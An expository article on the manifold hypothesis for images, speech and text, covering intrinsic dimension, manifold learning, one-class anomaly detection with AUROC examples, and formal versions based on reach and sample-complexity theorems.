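# The manifold hypothesis for natural data and the detection of points off the data manifold

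## Data as points in space, and what a manifold is

Computers store an image, a second of speech or a paragraph of text as hundreds or thousands of numbers. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that typical examples of such natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are numbers. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use it to explain why anyone can learn from such data at all. It also suggests a way to detect anomalies. If normal cases lie close to a surface, a case far from it is suspect.

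### Recordings as points

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a place on a map. Nobody can visualise such a space, but the distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, as in school geometry. Small changes to thousands of coordinates can therefore add up to a much larger distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, raising every number by 0.01 moves the point by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, though hardly any viewer would notice the change.

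A digital sound recording is a list of air pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, a one-second clip is a point in 16,000 dimensions. Researchers often first convert the clip into a spectrum, which lists its energy at each frequency. Roweis and Saul (2000), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, mention such spectra, along with pixel intensities, as data that can be treated as points.

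Text has to be turned into numbers before it can be treated as points, and researchers choose how to do this. One old method is to count the words. The survey *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005) gives the example of an email as a list of word counts, which easily runs to hundreds of dimensions. Counting discards word order, so two sentences with the same words in a different order become the same point. The usual method now is to pass the sentence through a trained neural network that returns a list of fixed length, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the sentence's embedding. Unlike a picture's coordinates, which come from the camera, a sentence's coordinates depend on which network the researcher picks, and two networks can place the same sentence in unrelated spaces.

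The space of all possible recordings is the ambient space. The count of numbers in one recording, written D, is the ambient dimension.

### Circles, curled sheets and flat maps

Each point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane has two coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 2. The intrinsic dimension of a shape, written d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. For the circle, d is 1, because one can only move forwards or backwards along it, and one number, the angle, is enough to give a point's position.

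At the rightmost point, (1, 0), the vertical direction runs along the circle and is called the tangent direction, while the horizontal direction, at right angles to it, leaves the circle and is called the normal direction. A step of 0.1 outwards along the normal ends 0.1 from the circle. A step of 0.1 along the tangent ends at (1, 0.1), only about 0.005 from the circle, and halving the step cuts that gap to about a quarter. This is what it means for a tangent direction to stay on the shape "to first order".

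Surfaces behave the same way. On a sphere of radius 1, walking a short distance ε from the north pole takes you about ε²/2 below the plane that touches the sphere at the pole (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025, *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*). On the Earth, the drop over one kilometre is roughly eight centimetres, which is why a town map can be flat.

A manifold is a shape that looks flat in this way around each of its points, a property called being locally Euclidean. Around every point of a d-dimensional manifold there is a patch that one can flatten onto a piece of ordinary d-dimensional space by a continuous map whose inverse is also continuous, so nothing tears and no two points merge. Mathematicians call this map a chart. Some manifolds need more than one chart. A circle needs two, because flattening all of it onto a line would mean cutting it somewhere.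 Cayton's survey assumes a single chart, and a footnote justifies this on the ground that every smooth, compact manifold has one. The circle is smooth and compact, so the footnote is wrong. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at its crossing point, which doesn't look like a line at any magnification.

The standard example of a curved manifold inside a larger space is a sheet of paper rolled up like a Swiss roll. The roll sits in three dimensions, but two numbers specify any position on the paper, so D is 3 and d is 2. (The paper looks like half a plane near its edges, so it is called a "manifold with boundary".) Each interior point has two tangent directions and one normal direction, which points off the paper towards the next layer. Straight-line distance can be a misleading measure of distance along the paper. Two points that face each other across the gap between layers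 may be one centimetre apart in a straight line but ten centimetres apart along the paper. For close neighbours on the same layer, the two distances are nearly equal.

A d-dimensional manifold in D dimensions has d tangent directions at each point and D − d normal ones, and for recorded data D − d can be very large. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) uses computer-rendered greyscale pictures of one face, each 64 by 64 pixels and therefore a point in 4,096 dimensions. Only the head's left-right angle, its up-down angle and the position of the light vary, so the pictures lie on a three-dimensional manifold, with 3 tangent directions at each picture and 4,093 normal ones. A random change to the pixels has, on average, less than a thousandth of its squared length along the manifold and the rest in normal directions.

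The manifold hypothesis is that typical data of a given kind lie on or near a manifold, or a union of several manifolds, whose intrinsic dimension is much smaller than the ambient dimension. This manifold or union is called the data manifold.

The hypothesis could be false. *Manifold Learning* (2014), a page of the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, lists the possibilities. The data may fill a large volume of the space, which is the classical situation in statistics. They may gather around a few separate points or along a flat subspace. A curved manifold is the most general of the low-dimensional cases. Machine learning researchers also use the word "manifold" more loosely than geometers do. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein warn that the structure researchers have in mind may not be perfectly smooth, locally Euclidean, or of the same dimension everywhere. Formal versions of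 the hypothesis must specify these properties, and they also limit how sharply the manifold may bend, through a quantity called reach.

### Where the idea came from

Two papers in the 22 December 2000 issue of *Science* established manifold learning as a named field. In one, Tenenbaum and colleagues presented Isomap, which links each data point to its nearest neighbours and estimates the distance along the surface between any two points by adding up the short steps between neighbours. It then places the points in a flat space of few dimensions in a way that preserves those distances as closely as possible. They gave Isomap 698 of the face pictures, in no particular order. These pictures were synthetic and built to have three degrees of freedom, and Isomap recovered three coordinates that correlated at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting. On 1,000 handwritten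 2s it also found meaningful coordinates, such as the size of the bottom loop, but Tenenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that these data had no clear manifold geometry.

Roweis and Saul's method, locally linear embedding, writes each point as a weighted mixture of its nearest neighbours, then looks for a low-dimensional layout in which the same weights still rebuild every point. It never estimates long distances. They applied it to, among other data, 2,000 photographs of one face, each stored as 560 numbers, and 5,000 words, each represented by its counts in 31,000 encyclopedia articles. Both methods need enough data that each point and its neighbours lie on a nearly flat patch of the manifold.

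Cayton reviewed this work in 2005, and later papers often cite the survey for the hypothesis, as *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) does. Cayton was more careful than many who cite it, and wrote that how far real data sets have such structure was "still being explored". The idea has an older history in neural network research, which Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues trace in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024). Some of the first autoencoders, networks that squeeze an input through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, date from 1991 and were meant for data of low intrinsic dimension. By 2013 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were using the hypothesis to explain why networks learn compact representations so well. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that it also explains why image generators that can learn a low-dimensional manifold tend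 to work better in practice. These include diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. The hypothesis is still a working assumption, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) introduces it as one.

### Learning from normal examples only

Somebody who wants to detect faulty parts, fraudulent payments or diseased tissue usually has many normal examples and few anomalous ones, and future anomalies may look nothing like the known ones. The usual response, described by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, is to build a model of normality from normal data and treat departures from it as anomalies. Learning to recognise a class from examples of that class alone is called one-class classification. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) also uses the term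 "semisupervised" anomaly detection for this setting, which Ruff and colleagues find confusing. They also doubt that the setting is common in its pure form, since in practice few data sets come with a guarantee that every example is normal, and a few undetected anomalies in the training data will distort the model.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a normal case, or it can miss an anomaly. Holding back some normal examples from training and counting how many the detector flags gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Estimating the miss rate requires anomalies, so *One-Class Classification* (2013), a survey of the field, recommends keeping a limited number of them for testing even when training uses none.

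Most detectors give each case a score, higher for stranger cases, and flag those that score above a threshold. One common way to set the threshold is to score 1,000 held-back normal examples and place it just above the 950th lowest score. About 5% of future normal cases will then raise an alarm, provided that they resemble the held-back examples. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour. A plant that takes 100,000 normal readings a day would get 5,000 false alarms daily, and its operators would soon switch the detector off. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies through.

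The right threshold differs from one user to the next, so researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A small example uses the circle again. Suppose that normal points lie near the circle of radius 1, with a little measurement noise, and that the score is a point's distance from the circle. (A real detector does not know the circle and has to work from the training points, for instance by checking whether a new point falls within a small ball around any of them.) Five test points arrive:

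| Point | What it really is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0) | normal | 0.01 |
| (0, 0.97) | normal | 0.03 |
| (0, −1.05) | anomaly | 0.05 |
| (−1.06, 0) | normal | 0.06 |
| (0.1, 0) | anomaly | 0.90 |

Two anomalies and three normal points make six pairs. One anomaly scores 0.90, higher than all three normal points. The other scores 0.05, higher than two of the normal points but lower than the third, which scores 0.06. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%.

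Computing the area under the curve gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal points flagged as the threshold drops from above 0.90. The detector first catches one of the two anomalies with no false alarms, then flags one of the three normal points before catching the second anomaly. The area under this staircase is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

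No threshold gets all five points right. At 0.10 the detector misses an anomaly, and at 0.04 it catches both but flags one of the three normal points. The AUROC also depends heavily on which anomalies the tester chose. Moving the hard anomaly from (0, −1.05) to (0, −2) raises its score to 1 and the AUROC to 100%, with the same detector and normal points.

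## The argument that images, speech and text concentrate on low-dimensional manifolds

Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow make the best-known case for the manifold hypothesis in their textbook *Deep Learning*. They argue that the hypothesis is at least approximately correct for images, sounds and text, though perhaps not for every kind of data. They observe that randomly generated examples almost never resemble real ones, and that real examples have other plausible examples close by. Other researchers add that a few causes generate the data, and that learning from it would be impossible if its intrinsic dimension were high.

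### Random recordings look like static

If you pick every pixel of an image at random, the result looks like the static on an untuned analogue television. Random letters give gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of 100 characters. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them were sensible English, a random string would have only a 1 in 10⁹³ chance of being one of them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that real images, sounds and texts are concentrated in a negligible part of the space of possible inputs, which is hard to dispute.

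However, a set can have high dimension even if random points almost never land in it. In 1,000 dimensions, a cube of side 0.07 inside a cube of side 1 fills 0.07¹⁰⁰⁰ of the larger cube's volume, or about 10⁻¹¹⁵⁵, because each dimension multiplies the fraction by 0.07. A random point in the large cube will in practice never land in the small one. Yet the small cube's intrinsic dimension is 1,000, because from any point inside it one can move a little in each of 1,000 independent directions without leaving it.

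Pictures provide a less artificial case. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness in a photograph, but not in static. Suppose we keep only those 32 by 32 greyscale pictures, with brightness from 0 to 1, in which no two adjacent pixels differ by more than 0.1. The 1,024 pixels form 512 separate side-by-side pairs, and a random pair meets this condition with probability 0.19, so we keep fewer than one random picture in 10³⁶⁹. But we keep a plain grey picture, even if each pixel's brightness independently changes by up to 0.05. The set of pictures we keep therefore has the full 1,024 dimensions, although such pictures are very rare.

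Bengio and colleagues concede that concentration is not sufficient, and they bring in neighbours to fill the gap.

### Typical examples have typical neighbours

A photograph still looks like a photograph if you dim it slightly, rotate an object in it or alter its colours a little, and a speaker can say the same word a little louder. Repeating such changes traces a path through the ambient space on which every point is a plausible image or recording. Bengio and colleagues expect most applications to involve several manifolds, since there may be no such path from human faces to cat faces. The 2015 draft chapter *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning* defines the local dimension as the number of independent small changes that turn one probable example into another, such as shifting an image by a tenth of a pixel.

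Listing harmless changes to an image gives only a lower bound on the dimension. To show that the dimension is small, one also has to argue that nearly all other changes spoil the image. Jones and Lanners (2026) argue in *Computing Diffusion Geometry* that changing the background colour is safe, while changing pixel values at random just looks like noise. This is right for large changes, but shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.01 is barely visible, so a small enough change in any direction is harmless. Cameras introduce such changes themselves, because each pixel picks up its own electronic noise. In *3L-D* (2026), a data set of low-light photographs, noise explains why some parts of the data have a higher estimated dimension than others.

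The hypothesis must therefore be that data lie near a manifold, and it depends on some changes moving a point much farther than others. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns 32 pixels from white to black. This changes 96 numbers by 1 and moves the image's point by √96, or about 9.8, whereas changing every number by 0.01 moves it by 0.55. Photographs would then form a thin layer that extends far in some directions and only a little in the rest.

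The same image gives reason to doubt that the layer is smooth. Moving the edge a second time changes the next column of pixels, so the second step is at right angles to the first. After 16 steps the whole image is black. The path is about 157 long, but its ends are only 39 apart in a straight line, because it turns at a right angle after every one-pixel step. The 2015 draft reports the same effect in an ordinary image: the tangent direction for shifting the image is almost perpendicular to the tangent direction for shifting a slightly moved copy. It concludes that methods that rely on nearest neighbours may need a very large number of examples to follow all the bends, and cannot generalise to bends they have no examples of.

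Text cannot be varied continuously, as an image can. The smallest edit replaces one character, which is enough to turn "the patient is now stable" into "the patient is not stable", and no string lies between the two. Strictly speaking, the possible strings are isolated points, with intrinsic dimension 0 and no tangent directions. One could count how many one-word replacements leave a sentence sensible, but that number is not a dimension. Embeddings place sentences in a continuous space, but almost no point of that space is the embedding of an actual sentence. Smoothness is not guaranteed there either. The tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject it for the embeddings of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The 2015 draft points out that concentration applies equally well to discrete data, but the neighbour argument carries over to text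 only by analogy.

### Few causes, and a photograph of gravel

The third argument, in Cayton's version, is that a data point may have thousands of features and yet be a function of only a few underlying parameters. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, attribute this to physical laws, giving as examples pictures of an object under different lighting and camera views, and the phonemes of speech, the basic sounds that distinguish words. In a talk of the same title about this work, Narayanan describes constraints that limit the degrees of freedom of the process that generates the data.

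A speaker makes sounds by moving the tongue, lips, jaw and vocal folds. Suppose ten numbers describe their positions and need updating twenty times a second. Then 200 numbers would account for a one-second clip that a computer stores as 16,000. These figures are illustrative, but the gap would still be wide if speech needed several times as many numbers.

There is some simple mathematics behind this. If k numbers determine a recording, and the recording varies smoothly with them, then the set of possible recordings has dimension k at most. The word "smoothly" is essential, because there are continuous but very jagged curves that pass through every point of a square. Nor does a small k ensure that the set is a manifold, since a single parameter can trace a figure eight. (Bengio and colleagues would still call this a manifold, since they let the dimension vary from point to point.)

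The premise clearly holds for the rendered faces on which Tenenbaum and colleagues tested Isomap, because only three factors vary among them. But their dimension is hard to estimate from the images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates, which range from 3.49 to 25.71, although six are below 6.

A photograph of gravel is harder to reconcile with the premise. Suppose a picture of one million pixels shows 2,000 pebbles. Each pebble could have had a slightly different position, orientation or colour without any change to the pebbles at the other end of the picture. With two numbers for position, three for orientation and three for colour, that makes 16,000 independent causes, not counting the pebbles' shapes. Pebbles can't overlap, which limits how far each one can move but doesn't reduce the number of causes, just as in the small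 cube.

Whether 16,000 causes are few depends on the picture's resolution. At full size, the picture contains three million numbers, so its intrinsic dimension would be about half a per cent of its ambient dimension, and the hypothesis holds in a weak form. At 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers about two pebbles, and the picture contains only 3,072 numbers but still has 16,000 causes. Its intrinsic dimension could then come close to the ambient one. Grass, foliage, hair and crowds, which are common in photographs, raise the same difficulty. The premise therefore suits a face in a studio much better than a hillside, and there is no reason to expect all natural images to have the same intrinsic dimension.

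The pebbles in a new photograph of gravel will not line up with those in any earlier photograph, so the new one may be far from all of them pixel by pixel. An anomaly detector that relies on pixel distance could therefore flag it even though it is normal.

### The inference from successful learning

The last argument starts from the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of examples a learner needs as the dimension of the data rises. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) gives the standard form. If a learner can assume little about what it has to learn, its error falls only as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples and d is the dimension. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about 10³⁰¹ times as many in 1,000 dimensions. But for networks that classify ImageNet,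 a large collection of labelled photographs, the paper cites errors that fall as P^(−0.3) to P^(−0.5). At those rates, halving the error takes only four to ten times as many examples.

Density estimation is the task of learning how probability is spread over a space. The number of examples required generally grows exponentially with the dimension D of the space, but exponentially only in d if the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, and much the same holds if they lie close to one. Image generators do learn such distributions, and one explanation is that the relevant dimension is small. On this basis, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see the generators' success as "strong implicit justification" for the manifold hypothesis.

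*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares two versions of an image generator that works on square patches of an image. One version predicts the clean image, and the other predicts a quantity that contains noise. Both work with patches of 48 numbers, but with patches of 768 numbers only the version that predicts the clean image works well, and the other fails completely. The paper attributes this to noise spreading over all 768 dimensions while images lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The result shows that images are much easier to predict than noise. But images would also be easier to predict if they filled all 768 dimensions unevenly, with most of their variation in a few directions, which strong correlations between neighbouring pixels would produce.

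Low intrinsic dimension would make learning feasible, but so would other regularities, so the fact that learning works does not establish that the data have low intrinsic dimension. *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) treats the manifold hypothesis as one of several assumptions that would make learning feasible, alongside symmetry and compositionality. Compositionality, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also discusses, is the idea that objects consist of parts, which in turn consist of smaller parts. Bengio and colleagues themselves give an example that needs no manifold. A learner that assumes only that nearby points have the same colour needs examples from every square of a checkerboard, but one that assumes the pattern repeats can predict the colour of squares it has no examples from.

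Favero and colleagues tested a regularity of this sort directly. They had a learning method estimate functions from examples, where each function was a sum of pieces that depended on only a few adjacent inputs. The inputs were spread evenly through a cube, so there was no low-dimensional manifold. When the method also looked at a few adjacent inputs at a time, the speed at which its error fell depended on the size of this window and not on the dimension of the data. In the basic case, a window of three inputs means that halving the error takes eight times the data, whatever the dimension. When the window covered the whole input, the curse of dimensionality returned. The experiments show that learning can avoid the curse even when the data fill the space. They don't show that photographs are learnable for the same reason, because the cubes had only nine dimensions in most runs and the functions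 were local by design. Favero and colleagues also consider images that contain M small features that can appear anywhere. Such images lie on a manifold of 2M dimensions, which is large if M is large, as with the pebbles. Favero and colleagues still expect a network that examines small patches to learn to classify these images well.

In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) propose a more general rival to the manifold hypothesis, called compositional sparsity. A function has this property if it is composed of a modest number of simpler functions, each of which takes only a few inputs. To approximate such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's structure needs on the order of d/ε². With 1,000 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, the first network may need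 on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters and the second on the order of 100,000.

But these figures concern what a network can represent, and a network still has to find the right parameters from examples. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, so compositional sparsity can't fully explain successful learning. Danhofer and colleagues accept that the manifold hypothesis, if true, would also explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality when approximating functions, and they suggest that the two ideas may be complementary.

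Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues could also reply that locality and compositional sparsity describe the function to be learned, such as the rule that assigns labels to pictures, whereas an image generator has to learn the distribution of the pictures. But distributions can also have structure that makes them easier to learn. Suppose that data are spread evenly over the 1,000-dimensional cube of side 0.07, and that a learner knows it is looking for a box but not where the box is. It can record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among its examples. With 200,000 examples, the resulting box will contain about 99% of future points. This works in 1,000 dimensions because the learner can treat each dimension separately.

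The manifold hypothesis doesn't apply to some tasks, even with unlimited data. One example is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock face and whose possible inputs form a finite table of whole numbers. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on modular arithmetic, and it learned to answer problems it had not seen in training. They argue that networks succeed at such tasks through a different kind of low-dimensional structure, in how their outputs respond to small changes around each training example.

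### What has to be measured

Jones and Lanners think the manifold hypothesis has the wrong name, because being low-dimensional and being a manifold are unrelated properties. The letter Y and the figure eight are one-dimensional but are not manifolds. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. The arguments about dimming, rotation and the number of causes all bear on the dimension of the data, though none of them gives a figure for it. They provide less evidence about whether the data has branches, crossings or sharp bends.

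A detector can make some use of concentration alone, because a recording far from every region where normal data occur is suspect whatever the dimension of those regions. The dimension determines whether a realistic number of examples can mark out those regions by distance. In the 1,000-dimensional cube, a new normal point is typically about 0.83 from the nearest of 200,000 training examples, hardly closer than its distance to an average one, about 0.90. Moving the cube's central point by 0.5 along one coordinate puts it well outside the cube but only about 0.81 from a typical training example. Balls around the training examples that are large enough to include most normal points would therefore include this one too. Smoothness also affects how well examples mark out the regions, because examples on either side of a sharp bend give little information about the bend itself. Whether natural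 data lie in smooth, low-dimensional regions has to be established by measuring real recordings.

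## Exact versions of the hypothesis

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, and a curve is a one-dimensional manifold. By itself, the statement that data lie on a low-dimensional manifold is therefore true of every finite data set, whether it contains photographs or random numbers, and no measurement can refute it. Mathematicians make it refutable by limiting the size of the manifold and how sharply it bends. They also have to specify whether the data lie exactly on the manifold or only near it, and whether one manifold is enough.

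### A curve through every data set

Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019) point out in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* that infinitely many manifolds pass through any finite set of points. In *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, Freeborn describes a curve through every point in a sample as the extreme case of overfitting, in which a model captures the noise and misses the structure behind it.

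Checking a curve against new data does not settle whether the data are one-dimensional, because a long enough curve can pass close to every point in a region. Suppose a curve runs back and forth across a square of side 1 in 50 rows, 0.02 apart, with the turns just outside the square. Every point in the square is within 0.01 of this curve, so new data from the square will always fall that close to a one-dimensional manifold, even if the data are two-dimensional and spread evenly over the square. The problem shows up in the curve's length, about 51, and in the radius of its turns, only 0.01.

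A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each ordinarily stored as one of 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. Because that number is finite, a single smooth curve can pass through all of them.

### Reach

Limits on a manifold's size apply to its volume, which is length for a curve, area for a surface, and so on in higher dimensions. Limits on how sharply it bends use its reach, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959. The reach is the largest distance such that every point of the ambient space closer than that to the manifold has exactly one nearest point on it. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) defines it equivalently as the distance from the manifold to its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest point on the manifold.

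For a manifold M there is also a formula:

reach(M) = inf |p − q|² / (2 dist(q − p, T_pM))

Here p and q run over all pairs of different points of M, and "inf" means the smallest value of the ratio, or the value it approaches from above if it has no smallest value. T_pM is the tangent space at p, the set of all directions tangent to M there, and dist(q − p, T_pM) is the distance from q to the line or plane tangent to M at p.

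The ratio |p − q|²/(2h), where h is the distance from q to the tangent plane at p, is the radius ρ of the ball that is tangent to M at p and whose surface passes through q. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, which gives |p − q|² = 2ρh. The centre of the ball is equally far from p and q, so the reach cannot exceed ρ. The reach is the smallest such radius over all pairs of points p and q in M.

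If p is the rightmost point, (R, 0), of a circle of radius R, and q is the point on the circle at an angle θ from p, then |p − q|² = 2R²(1 − cos θ). The tangent at p is vertical, so q lies R(1 − cos θ) from it. Dividing |p − q|² by twice this distance gives R for every θ ≠ 0, so the reach is R. This is also the distance from the circle to its centre, the only point with more than one nearest point on the circle.

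Take two parallel lines a distance g apart. If p and q are on the same line, q lies on the tangent at p, the denominator is zero, and the pair sets no limit on the reach. If they are on different lines and q is shifted by s along its line, the ratio is (g² + s²)/(2g). This is smallest when s is 0, so the reach is g/2. A single straight line has infinite reach, so the reach here is finite only because the lines are near each other. According to *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017), a manifold's reach is always set in one of two ways. Either the manifold has a region whose radius of curvature equals the reach, or two parts of it face each other across a gap of twice the reach. A Swiss roll whose layers are one centimetre apart has a reach of at most half a centimetre, however gently it curves.

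A sharp corner has reach 0. If two arms meet at a right angle, and p and q lie on different arms at distance t from the corner, then |p − q|² = 2t² and q is at distance t from the tangent at p. The ratio |p − q|²/(2t) is therefore t, which goes to 0 as the points approach the corner. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites the standard result that smooth, compact manifolds always have positive reach, although it may be tiny. A set with positive reach need not be a smooth manifold, however. A filled square has infinite reach, because every point outside it has exactly one nearest point in it. A lower bound on reach therefore does not limit the dimension, which the hypothesis has to fix separately.

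*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that, for manifolds inside a cube, a limit on reach restricts volume to some extent. In the plane, a curve of reach 0.01 is surrounded by a strip 0.02 wide that never overlaps itself, so inside a square of side 1 the curve cannot be much longer than 50. This restriction hardly matters in high dimensions because there is so much room. The 200,000 examples from the 1,000-dimensional cube of the previous section are typically 0.83 or more apart, so a curve can pass through all of them without sharp bends or near-contacts. Only a limit on volume excludes this curve, which is more than 150,000 long.

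### Exactly on the manifold, or near it

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give the literal reading of the hypothesis, in which the support of the distribution (the smallest closed set that carries all its probability) lies on a manifold of dimension d, smaller than the dimension D of the ambient space. Such a manifold has no D-dimensional volume, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness would have no volume, so the distribution has no probability density over the ambient space.

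The literal reading of the hypothesis is false if any of the data lies off the manifold, even a tiny share at a tiny distance. Camera noise makes it false for photographs, if we ignore the rounding of pixel values to 256 levels.

No finite sample could confirm the literal reading either. Suppose that data lie along a line with a short side branch, and that the branch carries one ten-thousandth of the probability. A sample of 1,000 points misses the branch about 90% of the time, and the data then look like a one-dimensional manifold. Choi (2026) accordingly argues in *Manifold Hypothesis* that one can certify, under suitable assumptions, that a smooth manifold lies near the support of the data, but that this does not establish that the support is itself a manifold.

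A more realistic version allows noise of bounded thickness. In a model by Genovese and colleagues, which Koulakis and Seibold use, each data point starts at a random point on the manifold and moves in a random normal direction by at most σ, where σ is smaller than the reach. For a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.1, the data fill a ring between radius 0.9 and radius 1.1. At σ = 1 the ring becomes a disc, and the shape of the data no longer shows that the manifold was a circle. The apparent dimension of the data also depends on scale. In the ring with σ = 0.1, the data spread in two directions over distances much smaller than 0.1 and follow a curve over somewhat larger distances.

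This version is false for given σ, τ, d and V if every d-dimensional manifold with reach at least τ and volume at most V is more than σ from at least one data point. A single stray recording can make it false, so in practice researchers relax it further and allow a small share of the data to lie anywhere.

The picture with the moving edge from the previous section shows that noise can easily move an image farther than the reach. The picture's path turns a right angle after every step of 9.8, so its reach is 0. If we round each corner with a circular arc, the reach is at most 4.9, because neighbouring arcs have to share the step between them. Noise of about 0.01 in every number stays well within this limit, but noise of 0.1 exceeds it by moving an image 5.5.

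When the noise stays within the reach, the number of examples needed to locate the manifold depends on d, not on D. Genovese and colleagues proved that the largest error of the best possible estimate falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the error takes four times as many examples if d is 2 and about 2,000 times as many if d is 20.

### Several manifolds, and shapes that are not manifolds

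A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) consider this unrealistic for images of handwritten digits, because one would not expect an 8 to vary in exactly as many ways as a 1. Under their union of manifolds hypothesis, the support of the data consists of separate connected manifolds, each with its own dimension. They support the hypothesis with experiments on image classes. Only the possible difference in dimension is new, since separate manifolds of the same dimension together form a single disconnected manifold. This version would be false if two of the pieces touched or if the dimension changed within a piece.

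Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, drop the requirement that the pieces be separated. A letter Y, made up of three arms and a junction point, then satisfies the hypothesis, as does a figure eight. This version also needs limits, because any finite data set is trivially a collection of zero-dimensional manifolds, one for each point.

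*Testing the variety hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) replaces manifolds with algebraic varieties, the solution sets of polynomial equations. Varieties need not be smooth manifolds. For example, xy = 0 describes two crossing lines, and y² = x³ describes a curve with a cusp, a sharp tip. The paper limits the degree of the polynomials but not the reach, since even smooth varieties of low degree can have arbitrarily small reach. The smooth curve xy = 0.00005, for instance, has two branches that almost meet at the origin, and its reach is 0.01. Without the limit on degree, the hypothesis would be trivial, because any 1,000 points in the plane with different horizontal positions lie on the graph of a polynomial of degree at most 999.

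### A theorem about testing

Fefferman and colleagues proved that one can test the hypothesis from examples alone, given limits on the manifold's volume and reach. They assume the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and the examples are independent random draws. The user chooses a dimension d, a largest volume V, a smallest reach τ, a tolerated error ε and a permitted chance δ of a wrong answer. The candidates are all smooth manifolds without edges in the ball that have dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ.

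The measure of fit is the mean squared distance from a random data point to the manifold. This can be small even when a few points lie far from the manifold. If 99% of the data lie exactly on a manifold and 1% lie 0.5 away from it, the mean squared distance is only 0.0025. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that rare but normal cases lie near the manifold, so a method that treats distant points as anomalies may flag them wrongly.

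The algorithm returns one of two answers, which involve a constant C that depends only on d:

- **Fit:** some manifold of dimension d, with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C, has a mean squared distance of at most Cε.
- **No fit:** no manifold of dimension d, with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ, has a mean squared distance of ε/C or less.

For any distribution, at least one of the two answers is true. When both are true, the algorithm may return either. The probability that it returns a false answer is at most δ.

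The number of examples it needs is of the order of

n = (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V (1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

N is roughly the number of nearly flat patches that cover the manifold. By Federer's formula, as restated in *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023), a manifold of reach τ departs from its tangent plane by at most s²/(2τ) over a distance s. A patch of width √(ετ) is therefore flat to within ε/2, and covering a volume V takes about V/(ετ)^(d/2) such patches. The other term in N limits the patches to the size of the reach.

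The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula. Narayanan and Mitter had already shown in 2010, in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, that the number of examples need not depend on it. N rises steeply with the intrinsic dimension d. With V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is 1,100 for d = 2, about 33,000 for d = 3 and about 10¹⁵ for d = 10. Doubling the volume doubles N, while halving the reach multiplies it by between 2^(d/2) and 2ᵈ.

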